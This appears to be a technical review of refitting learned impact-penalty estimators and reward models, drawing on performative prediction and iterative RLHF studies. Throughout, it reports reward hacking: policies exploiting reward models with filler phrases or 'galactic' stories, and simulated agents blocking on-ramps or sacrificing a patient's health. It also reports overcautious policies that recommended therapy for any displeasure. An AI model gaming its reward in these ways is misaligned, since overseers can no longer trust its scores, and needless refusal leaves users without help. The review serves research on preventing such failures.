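The sensitivity can be much higher in tasks with many steps, because penalty errors at every step add up in the long-run values. Small changes in action choices also add up, since each one changes the states in which the agent makes later choices.

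### Two routes that never settle

The following example fails because the estimator is too simple. An agent chooses among three routes, with λ = 1. Routes A and B each have a task reward of 5 and a true penalty of 4, so each has a true score of 1. Route D has a reward of 2 and no penalty, so it is the best choice. The estimator predicts D's penalty correctly, but it has only one adjustable number, w. It predicts a penalty of w for A and 4 − w for B, so raising one prediction lowers the other.

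At the start, w is 0 and A appears to have no penalty. The policy takes the route with the highest estimated score, choosing A if A and B are tied, and the designer relabels that route exactly. The estimator then minimizes its squared error on the data. The table compares a one-parameter estimator with a two-parameter estimator, whose estimates for A and B can change independently. Both start with estimates of 0 for A and 4 for B.

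| Round | One parameter, latest data only | One parameter, all data kept | Two parameters, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes A, then w = 4 | takes A, then w = 4 | takes A, then estimates are 4 and 4 |
| 2 | takes B, then w = 0 | takes B, then w = 2 | takes D |
| 3 | takes A, then w = 4 | takes A, then w ≈ 2.67 | takes D |
| 4 | takes B, then w = 0 | takes B, then w = 2 | takes D |

If the designer retrains the estimator on only the latest data, the policy alternates between A and B forever. After a visit to A, the estimator correctly predicts a penalty of 4 for A but predicts 0 for B, and after a visit to B it does the reverse.

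If the designer keeps all the data, w equals 4 times the share of visits that went to A. The swings become smaller and w approaches 2, so the estimator converges, but it predicts a penalty of 2 for both routes instead of 4. The policy keeps switching between them. It never chooses D, however many labels the designer collects, because the two predicted penalties always add up to 4. At least one of them is therefore 2 or less, and that route appears to score at least 3, compared with 2 for D.

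With two parameters, the policy chooses D from the second round on. If both estimates started at 0, it would try A, then B, and choose D in the third round.

The earlier guarantees don't help here. The counting argument assumes a free value for every pair, and the bound from the eluder dimension assumes that the estimator can match the truth. DAgger's guarantee holds, but it only ensures an error close to that of the best single value of w, whose squared error is 4.

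The convergence theorem applies to this example if the policy chooses by softmax, at a high enough temperature τ, instead of taking the maximum. D's labels don't affect w, so only the visits to A and B matter. The squared error is (w − 4)² on A and w² on B, so γ is 2. With the distance between the two routes set to 1, the slope of the loss differs by 8 between them, so β is 8 and ε has to be below γ/β = ¼. Changing one penalty by one unit shifts the choice probabilities by at most 1/(4τ). Raising w by one unit has twice that effect, because it raises A's estimated penalty and lowers B's, so ε is 1/(2τ), which is below ¼ when the temperature is above 2.

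This limit is exact in the example. Let u = w − 2. A round of retraining on only the latest data changes u to −2 tanh(u/τ). With τ = 2.5, |u| shrinks by at least a fifth in every round, so w settles at 2. With τ = 1, w eventually alternates between about 0.09 and 3.91. But the policy that the loop settles on with τ = 2.5 is not a good one, since it takes D only about a quarter of the time and has an average true score of about 1.25.

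### Training on older data as well

Keeping all the data stabilized the estimator in the example, and similar results have been proved more generally. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies retraining on mixtures of data from earlier rounds. It shows that the convergence rate of Perdomo and colleagues is the best possible for retraining on the latest data alone, since on some problems the distance shrinks by a factor of exactly εβ/γ per round. It also proves that averaging the last two rounds can do better. Under slightly different assumptions, the quantity that had to be below 1 for convergence can be as high as about 1.155.

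The gain is larger in the two-route example because its errors alternate in sign, so averaging cancels them. With data from the last two rounds, the next u is about −(current u + previous u)/τ for small deviations, which shrink whenever the temperature τ is above 1, rather than above 2. With data from all rounds, w converges to 2 at any temperature.

Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem in which no mixture of past rounds converges faster than (εβ/2γ)^t after t rounds. If ordinary retraining reduces the distance to the stable point by a factor of 0.8 per round, a mixture could at best reach 0.4 on that problem. A penalty for moving far from the previous model doesn't improve this limit. They also prove that mixtures have the same stable points as retraining on the latest data, so under their assumptions, old data can help the loop reach a stable point but can't give it a better one.

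In simulated credit scoring, where applicants change their data in response to the model, using a window of two rounds instead of one cut the change in loss caused by the applicants' reaction by nearly half, especially early on. Longer windows helped less and less, while time per round and memory grew in proportion to the window. This result is a reason to keep old labels in a refitting loop, where computing a label takes far more work than storing it.

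### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover it. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, instead use the fact that squared error is strongly convex in the network's predictions, whatever its architecture. They assume that the data respond smoothly to changes in the predictions and prove that retraining converges at a linear rate if the response is weak enough.

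The full result requires a convex class of models, meaning that the average of any two models is also in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form such a class, so Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for them. If the network can approximate the best prediction with an error of at most κ, and the response is at most half as strong as the convex case allows, the models converge to a neighborhood of the stable point, with size proportional to κ. In simulated credit scoring with a small two-layer network, retraining behaved as predicted.

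The difficulty for refitting is that Mofakhami and colleagues measure the change in the data by the chi-squared divergence, which sums (new probability − old probability)²/(old probability) over all data points. If the new policy visits a state that the old one never visited, the old probability is zero and the divergence is infinite. The loop has to handle exactly this kind of event, such as the first visit to the glass table. Using the earth mover's distance instead would avoid the infinity, but Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case where retraining then oscillates between two models forever, even if the data respond very weakly.

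A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can be enormous. At a temperature of 0.1, an action that scores 5 less than the best one has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². A guarantee that depends on such ratios has no practical value. At high temperatures the ratios are moderate, but the agent regularly takes actions that it rates as bad.

### The loop from the policy's side

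The reward the policy is trained on changes from round to round, because the estimated penalty depends on the states the previous policy visited. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) analyzes agents whose rewards and transitions depend on their own policy, such as recommender systems that change how users behave and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians behave. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about.

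Their proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair. The agent maximizes its reward minus a regularization term proportional to the sum of the squares of these numbers, which discourages it from concentrating on a few pairs. Repeated retraining converges if the weight of this term is greater than

12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5S εₚ) / (1 − discount factor)⁴

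where S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions respond to the occupancy measure. In the refitting loop the transitions stay the same, so εₚ is zero. For 50 states and a discount factor of 0.97, the weight still has to exceed about 10 billion times εᵣ. A term that large could swamp the task reward unless εᵣ were tiny. Mandal and colleagues believe that a more careful analysis could improve some of their bounds.

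Their experiments needed much less regularization. One agent moved through a gridworld while others could override its moves, deciding whether to do so by a softmax rule in response to its policy. With a regularization weight of 1, retraining failed to converge when the others responded very sharply, at a softmax temperature of 1/200. With a milder response, retraining converged only if the weight was large enough, and larger weights made it converge faster. When the agent took gradient steps instead of retraining fully, small steps converged and large ones diverged.

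εᵣ is probably not finite when the estimator is refit with exact labels. If the estimator can set the value for each state-action pair independently, one visit fully corrects the penalty for that pair, so the reward jumps as soon as the policy's visits to the pair rise above zero. The counting argument allows such jumps because each can happen only once, but the proof by Mandal and colleagues does not. Neither argument covers an estimator that generalizes across states and also jumps when new data arrive.

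When the agent learns from samples, Mandal and colleagues also need an overlap condition. The deployed policy must visit, often enough, every state-action pair that the optimal policy in the changed environment would visit. A penalized policy violates this condition if it avoids a harmless route because the penalty on that route is overstated.

Even where retraining converges, the stable policy may not be the best one. One small example has a single state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability p, the rewards are ½ − ep for a and ½ + ep for b, where e is a small positive number. Always taking b is stable and earns ½ per step. Taking a a quarter of the time earns ½ + e/8 on average, but this policy is not stable, because b has the higher reward whenever p is above zero. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025),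 all earlier work on agents whose policies change their environment uses repeated retraining to find stable policies and accepts that they are suboptimal.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to environments with many states whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The original proof does not carry over because the regularized objective is no longer strongly concave, the equivalent of strong convexity for an objective that the agent maximizes. For general function approximators such as neural networks, Mandal and colleagues leave the question open and warn that a stable policy might not exist.

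## What happened when reward models were retrained round after round?

Retraining a reward model on its policy's latest behavior made exploitation less severe in most published tests with language models, but the gains shrank over time. In the most systematic study, by Wolf and colleagues, the gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained. In a 2026 experiment, however, the policy still exploited the reward model after one retraining aimed at known exploits, partly in new ways.

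These loops resemble refitting, with a prompt as the state, the language model's response as the action, and the reward model in place of the estimator. The reward model usually learns from a judge's choices between two responses to the same prompt, much as Christiano and colleagues' predictor learned from choices between clips.

### Training against a fixed reward model

Human judgments take a long time to collect, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. Such a stand-in is called a gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They kept these smaller models fixed while training policies against them.

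They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to write the response than the old one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. By the same formula, it is back at its starting value when d is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak, so a policy that trains for too long can lose everything it gained.

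Simple random error would not cause this fall. If the learned score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, choosing responses with higher learned scores would still raise the true score, but by less than the learned score suggests. If the noise varied as much as the true score, the true score would rise half as fast as the learned score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall needs another explanation. Errors that grow as the policy leaves the training data could explain it.

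Four training passes over the same labeled comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should train for a given number of comparisons.

### Fresh comparisons from people

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of training data there. To address this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the existing data. They then trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, and planned to repeat the process indefinitely. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses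 less varied, they collected data from several checkpoints and rounds at once.

Their controlled test compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the early models. The other was split evenly among the early models, a method that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, and the retrained policies. Two 52-billion-parameter policies were then trained with identical settings, one against each resulting reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, which the amount of data can't explain because the datasets were the same size. But the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the retrained policies' data alone.

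Labels also became harder to learn as the responses improved. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons between early responses but only 67% of comparisons between responses from the retrained policies. Its predictions of how much the policies had improved still didn't match the crowdworkers' ratings.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists a 2020 summarization project as using methods similar to those of Bai and colleagues, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add Meta's Llama 2 in *RLHF Workflow*. Dong and colleagues note that the data, models and training details behind Llama 2 and Bai and colleagues' work are not fully public, so outsiders can't easily test which parts of the loop matter.

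### Four rounds with a known truth

Wolf and colleagues ran the whole loop with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that it trained against had 70 million or 160 million. Each round had three steps:

1. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
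2. A new reward model trained on the labels.
3. The policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

Round 1 uses labels from the starting policy, so it is ordinary training against a fixed reward model, and four rounds include three refits. Wolf and colleagues ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one configuration with four. A run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model.

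The evaluation used 2,000 instructions held out from training. The round 1 policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. When every round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive at the same KL divergences with every method of combining the data. The gap between the learned score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round.

Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the latest labels only, on an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or on all labels so far. Training on the latest labels only did much better in round 4 than in round 1, even though it used 1,000 instructions in every round. The improvement must therefore be due at least partly to where the labels came from.

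The reward model trained on all the labels did best, mainly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but by round 4 it had four times as many labels as the others. Sampling from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest data, so most of the advantage of keeping all the labels seems to come from the amount of data. This fits the results of Gao and colleagues.

Combining the reward models was less effective than combining their data. Averaging the scores or parameters of all the models so far did about as well as using the latest one. By the fourth round, however, averaging the scores of the larger reward models, or taking the lowest score that any of them gave, came close to the result of keeping all the data. For a power estimator, taking the lowest score would mean using the largest penalty that any past estimator predicts. This might protect against understated penalties, but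 it would also preserve every overstated one.

#### The error that remained

The gains shrank with each round and had mostly flattened after three. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy was far enough from its starting point. The average scores reflected only part of this difference.

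Wolf and colleagues conclude that eliminating overoptimization completely "remains unattainable". Four rounds with small models can't establish that, because the reward models might have improved further with more labels, parameters or rounds. The study measured the size of the gap but didn't record which exploits caused it. The remaining error could come from old exploits that the data never fully corrected or from new ones that appeared in each round.

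#### Why continued policies did not recover

Results depended heavily on whether each round restarted the policy or continued from the previous one. The continued policy overoptimized again in round 2, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 or 4. With the same method of sampling labels, a policy that restarted from its original version improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues suggest that long training had reduced the variety of the continued policy's responses, so it could no longer explore enough to recover.

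They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final parameters. This method improved steadily on average, but it did not fix the runs that had overoptimized badly. Restarting was more robust, although it discards what the policy has learned. The difference was smaller with the larger reward model, possibly because the policies overoptimized less to begin with.

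### Updating after every batch

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model throughout training. The policy solves mathematics problems, and the reward model scores each response using the problem and a reference answer. After each batch, the policy trains on these scores, and the reward model then trains on new pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

The labels come from Math-Verify, a program that uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with the reference. In a test on 1,098 responses, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it missed 37% of the correct ones, often because it couldn't parse the answer's format. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to pick correct responses but not to find incorrect ones. For the incorrect half of each pair, a language model rewrites a correct response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the result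 fails.

They trained two small language models in this way and averaged their accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Reward model updated throughout | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Training against the frozen reward model made both language models worse than they were at the start. The damage may be even larger than the table shows, because the five individual scores reported for the first model with the frozen reward average 29.2%, not 38.91%. On one of the problem sets, accuracy started to collapse around step 120, as the learned reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

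The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the frozen model's 89.42%. The two led to very different policies, so one could not tell from the fixed test set which reward model a policy could exploit. An estimator of attainable utility could have the same problem if the designer tested it only on old states.

On both language models, the updated reward model was only about half a percentage point better than using Math-Verify directly. Continuous refitting therefore prevented a collapse but added little beyond Math-Verify, the source of its labels. Power estimators have no source of labels that is as easy to use.

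### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether they could update a reward model without new labels as its policy changed. They note that a reward model usually can't match human judgment exactly, so even with unlimited data, the best fit depends on which responses the data contain, as it did for the one-parameter estimator in the two-route example. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is therefore not the best one for a later policy.

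Their method keeps the original comparisons but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. If a₁ and a₂ are the two responses in a pair, π₁ is the starting policy and π is the current one, the weight is

w = π(a₁)π(a₂) / (π₁(a₁)π₁(a₂))

where π(a) is the probability that policy π writes response a. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each response, for example, the pair counts four times as much. In theory, with enough data, this gives the reward model that fits the current policy's responses best. In practice, a few pairs with huge weights can dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times more likely under the current policy then counts only about 1.4% more.

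After the policy trains on 100,000 samples, the reward model is retrained with new weights and the policy continues training. The win rate is how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model scores the policy's response above a reference response. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 62.9% with a fixed reward model and 73.6% with two retrainings, averaged over three seeds. Most of the other experiments used one seed. The reweighted method beat the fixed reward model in all six combinations of task and policy, although the gain was only about three or four points in two chatbot tests.

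Much of the gain that Ackermann and colleagues report seems to come from updating the reference policy. Like many such methods, theirs penalizes the policy more the further it moves from a reference policy. After each retraining, they replace the reference with the latest policy, which allows the policy to move further. In a single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not require retraining the reward model.

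The same experiments included a method that did label new responses, but synthetically instead of with the gold model. It did worse than the fixed reward model in three of four comparisons, although Ackermann and colleagues had to build their own version of it and, in summarization, trained it on fewer samples. Retraining on new states is probably not enough if the labels are poor.

Reweighting looks less promising for impact penalties. A language model gives every response some probability, so the ratio of probabilities always exists, whereas an agent's old data may contain no broken vases to reweight. For a long episode, the weight would also be a product of ratios over many steps, which tends to vary enormously.

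### Writing new penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, left the reward model unchanged and corrected its mistakes from outside. In their method, called Dynalize, a penalty is a written description of an undesirable behavior and has nothing to do with power or impact. The training reward is

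reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply)

The policy has already learned to write good responses and trains for another 200 steps, with 512 responses per step. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favor. It can add at most one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the flaw in responses to at least two different prompts. A third language model checks each response against the current list of penalties. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

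Baldo and colleagues tested the method on clinical counseling and on creative writing. An external benchmark for each task served as the measure of quality, on a scale from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for writing:

| Point in training | Counseling, reward model only | Counseling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
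| Average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, training on the reward model alone produced a higher reward model score but lower quality than Dynalize. Dynalize reduced the decline after the best checkpoint but did not eliminate it. The language model GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, which could favor Dynalize. Two other judges' ratings of the same counseling conversations showed similar or larger advantages for Dynalize across steps 150 to 200. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for writing.

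#### Which penalties stayed

The language model found 20 flaws in counseling and 15 in writing. The most common counseling flaws became less frequent once penalized but never disappeared, so their penalties stayed on the list to the end. These flaws included telling patients what they had realized before they had said so, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler such as "Okay, so". Rarer flaws, such as unprompted reassurance that an exercise would not be a burden, disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties left the list.

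In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length was added to the list at step 25, later dropped, and added again with a revised description at step 45. The policy had apparently returned to writing at excessive length once the list no longer penalized it. This is a small example of the cycling that can happen when a refitting loop discards old labels.

With the reward model alone, the exploits spread widely. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". More than 90% of the counseling replies showed at least one of the 20 flaws. The replies averaged over four flaws each, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

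#### Retraining the reward model on the known exploits

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the list of flaws could repair the reward model itself. They paired responses that triggered no penalty and scored high under the original reward model with responses to the same prompts that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

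The new model was also exploitable. As the policy trained against it, the benchmark score rose and then declined while the reward model's score kept rising. Test-set accuracy, which was 78.61% for the new model and 78.48% for the old one, had not revealed the problem. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new model, they found 15 flaws, which they describe as mostly different from the earlier ones.

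The lists overlap more than that description suggests. Both include "stacked multi-part questions" and replies that restate the patient's words at length before asking anything. Other flaws are new, such as ending a conversation with a single curt word. The new pairs had trained the reward model to give lower scores to several kinds of padding, so it may have started to overvalue short replies, although the experiment didn't test this.

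This is evidence that one retraining on known exploits is not enough, but it is weaker evidence against refitting in general. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvements over three refits. The new labels could also carry over some of the original reward model's errors, because that model had to give the preferred response a high score. Psychologists' judgments had provided the original labels, but no psychologist compared the new pairs.

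### What carries over to power estimators

The case for collecting new states carries over most directly from reward models to estimators of attainable utility. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, labels on the current policy's responses were more useful than the same number of labels on the starting policy's responses, and the same should hold for these estimators. Keeping old labels should also help. The case for it is stronger than with reward models, because attainable utility labels stay valid in a fixed environment, while human preferences can change.

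Restarting the policy may be harder in a game like SafeLife. Wolf and colleagues restarted from a language model that could already write reasonable answers, and a term in the reward discouraged it from moving too far from that starting point. A SafeLife agent restarts from random behavior, so it has no competent starting policy to stay close to.

The largest difference between these studies and retraining a power or impact estimator is in the labels. All these studies had a ready-made source of labels, such as a gold model, a crowdworker or a program that checks answers. A gold model can label a pair by scoring two responses, while rollouts take far more computation and give only lower bounds on attainable utility. The gold model is also a neural network, like the reward models trained to imitate it, so its scores may be easier to learn than true attainable utilities. The two methods above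 that used less reliable labels had worse results, which suggests that the success of refitting with a gold model may not extend to a weak labeler.

Most of the studies also scored each response on its own. Ackermann and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, so an error in the reward model affects one score, whereas an impact estimator's errors add up over a long episode. The closest test of a long episode was a second counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Training on the reward model alone again raised scores while quality fell, even though the reward model could see the earlier replies. Dynalize also kept the benchmark score high here, but Baldo and colleagues did not test a retrained reward model on these longer conversations.

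An impact penalty has an advantage over a reward model because the agent's task reward doesn't depend on the estimator. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the learned score was almost the entire objective, and the policy lost skills it had before training. If an impact estimator fails completely and predicts no penalty anywhere, the agent still has a correct task reward and behaves like one trained without a penalty. It may cause all the side effects the penalty should have prevented, but it can still do the task.

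Training with reward models has also produced the opposite failure, an agent that is too cautious. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Crowdworkers had been asked to choose the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests. The equivalent for an impact penalty would be to label more actions that are useful and have little impact, since the refitting loop leaves most overstated penalties uncorrected.

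## Does a refitted estimator hold against a new policy, longer training or a deliberate adversary?

A refitted estimator can hold against new policies trained the same way as the ones it learned from. It can fail when a policy trains for much longer, and adversaries have repeatedly found new weaknesses in systems that researchers had hardened through similar rounds of retraining. The evidence comes from learned reward functions, Go programs and language models.

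### Errors that one line of policies never meets

The loop relabels only the pairs that its own policies visit. Those policies share a task reward, a penalty weight λ, a learning algorithm and a training length, so they are likely to behave similarly, and the stable point may reflect that shared behavior.

In the four-route example, no route had a higher estimated score than the one chosen at the stable point, because the policy compared all four. A neural-network policy compares only the options it has found by exploring. Suppose a fifth route leads through a heavy door and has a task reward of 10, a true penalty of 9 and an estimated penalty of 1. Its estimated score is 9, compared with 6 for route D, where the loop stopped. But if no policy in the line learned to open the door, the stopping test still passes. A new policy that happens to open the door early in training will settle on this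 route, which has a larger true penalty than any of the other four.

A change of task can have the same effect. Suppose a route has a task reward of 3, a true penalty of 9 and an estimated penalty of 0. Its apparent score of 3 is too low for any policy to take it. If the designer reuses the estimator for a second task that rewards the same route with 8, its apparent score rises to 8 and the new policy takes it, although its true score is −1.

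### Training a fresh policy on a learned reward

Reward-learning researchers met this problem early, for example when Ibarz and colleagues trained new Atari agents against frozen reward predictors. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) illustrates the cause in a gridworld, where a learned reward function closely matched the true reward on its training transitions but had learned a different rule and gave significantly different values elsewhere. In another test, a distorted learned reward still produced a good policy, so one successful policy is weak evidence that the reward function behind it is accurate.

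In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a new policy as their main test. After reward learning ended, they froze the reward model, trained a randomly initialized policy against it, and scored that policy on the true reward. They called this policy the "relearner" and the one trained alongside the reward model the "sampler".

McKinney and colleagues worked mainly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds, so they had already refitted it many times before the test. A program compared the clips using the true reward, with some random error. They varied only how long the sampler trained, up to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model.

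Training the samplers for longer improved them but made the relearners worse. With 8 million steps, the clips came mostly from behavior that already earned a high reward, while with 1 million they ranged from poor to good behavior. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good behavior and gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out behaving badly. In a 10-by-10 gridworld, however, extra sampler training left the relearners' performance about the same.

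If this explanation is right, a refitting loop that collects states only from fully trained policies has the same gap, because its estimator would have little data on the states a policy passes through while it is still learning. Collecting states from checkpoints throughout training would help fill that gap.

The second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow opening, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers rarely left that room, so the data contained little about the other one, and single reward networks sometimes mistakenly predicted high rewards there. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks trained on different samples of the data, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging shrank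 the false rewards, so they no longer exceeded the real ones. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the difference in how relearners would do.

An impact estimator could use the same remedy, but the order of averaging matters. Suppose two networks predict that an action changes an attainable utility by +4 and −4. Averaging the predicted changes gives 0, so there is no penalty, while averaging the two penalties gives 4. Averaging the penalties is safer because it never gives a smaller result, but it also penalizes harmless actions more when the networks are noisy.

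McKinney and colleagues warned that their environments were simple and that their remedies might not work at a larger scale. Later work on harder tasks found repaired rewards that successfully trained fresh policies.

### Repairing a reward with a learned correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person has written and that a policy can exploit. They keep this function and add a neural network g that learns a correction for each transition:

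repaired reward = written reward + g

In each round, a policy trains on the current repaired reward. A person, or in the experiments a program, then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which might be an existing policy or one built from simple rules. Finally, the method refits g to all the comparisons so far.

A wrong ranking leaves open which side to correct. If the written reward prefers trajectory 1 and the person prefers trajectory 2, g could lower the reward of the first or raise that of the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose the first option because most known exploits involve rewards that are too high. Their loss is

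preference loss + w₁ · (average g² on pairs that the written reward ranked correctly) + w₂ · (average g² on the preferred trajectory of the other pairs)

Here g² is the square of the correction summed over a trajectory. The second term discourages changes where the written reward was already right, and the third discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so g can eventually correct errors of other kinds.

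An understated impact penalty also makes the reward too high, so the same design could apply to a refitted estimator. The designer would keep the original estimator and learn a correction that mostly raises penalties. This would protect estimates that were already right but slow the correction of overstated penalties.

#### What the theory covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a variant of the method that explores more. Regret is the total amount, over T rounds, by which the policies that collect the data fall short of the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds reduce it to roughly a tenth. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions and a return that is linear in known features of the trajectory. The bound matches an earlier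 method's up to constants.

The variant compares the current policy with the reference policy only when that comparison is informative enough. Otherwise it compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain among those that could still be optimal. Finding such a pair is intractable with neural networks, so the experiments always compared the current policy with the reference. The regret bound therefore does not cover the experiments.

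For this simpler version, a second theorem shows that a policy that stays the same for two consecutive rounds does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The data from the earlier round already include comparisons of its trajectories with the reference's, and the repaired reward agrees with those comparisons. Since the policy is optimal for the repaired reward, its trajectories rank at least as high as the reference's under that reward, and therefore under the true reward too. The theorem assumes noise-free preferences and comparisons covering every trajectory that either policy can produce, but neither assumption held in the experiments.

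This guarantee is about a stable point, and it has the same weakness as the earlier guarantee for impact penalties, which promises only that the agent does no worse than by doing nothing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example where the policy moves to a state that is better than the reference's but not the best one. The next comparison agrees with the written reward, so the loop stops without further correction. In a more favorable example, one comparison is enough to find the best of n actions, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average.

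#### The benchmarks and the retraining test

The four benchmarks come from an earlier study of reward hacking:

| Task | Steps per episode | What the policy did under the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | 192 | Kept strict lockdowns at low infection rates |
| Giving insulin for type 1 diabetes | 5,760 | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
| Steering a fleet of cars | 300 | Blocked a highway on-ramp to raise average speed |
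| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 100 | Went to a sprinkler that made tomatoes look watered |

The repaired rewards produced policies that scored above 0 on all four tasks, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. In an analysis with nine seeds, the method beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on every task except traffic. The baselines included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the reference policy. No baseline significantly outperformed the method on any task once the comparisons began.

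Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialized one left performance largely unchanged, which the researchers attribute to how well the random policy covered states and actions. The written reward did have to contain some information, since the method did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato gridworld when a random neural network replaced that reward. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, and doubling the noise in its choices reduced performance.

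Citing McKinney and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch against the finished rewards, using new seeds. These policies were near-optimal on the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, performance stayed the same on the traffic task, improved on the pandemic task and eventually deteriorated on the glucose task. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair.

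The glucose task has by far the longest episodes, so small errors have more steps to add up, though the experiment did not test whether this was the cause. The result means that when an impact estimator passes a test with fresh policies, it has passed only for the training budget tested. A designer who later trains an agent for longer, or lets it keep learning after deployment, may need another refitting round.

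### Searching for errors on purpose

Adversarial training treats the problem as a game. One player looks for inputs where a model fails, and the other trains the model to handle them. For an impact estimator E, the aim would be

min over E of max over π of L(E, π)

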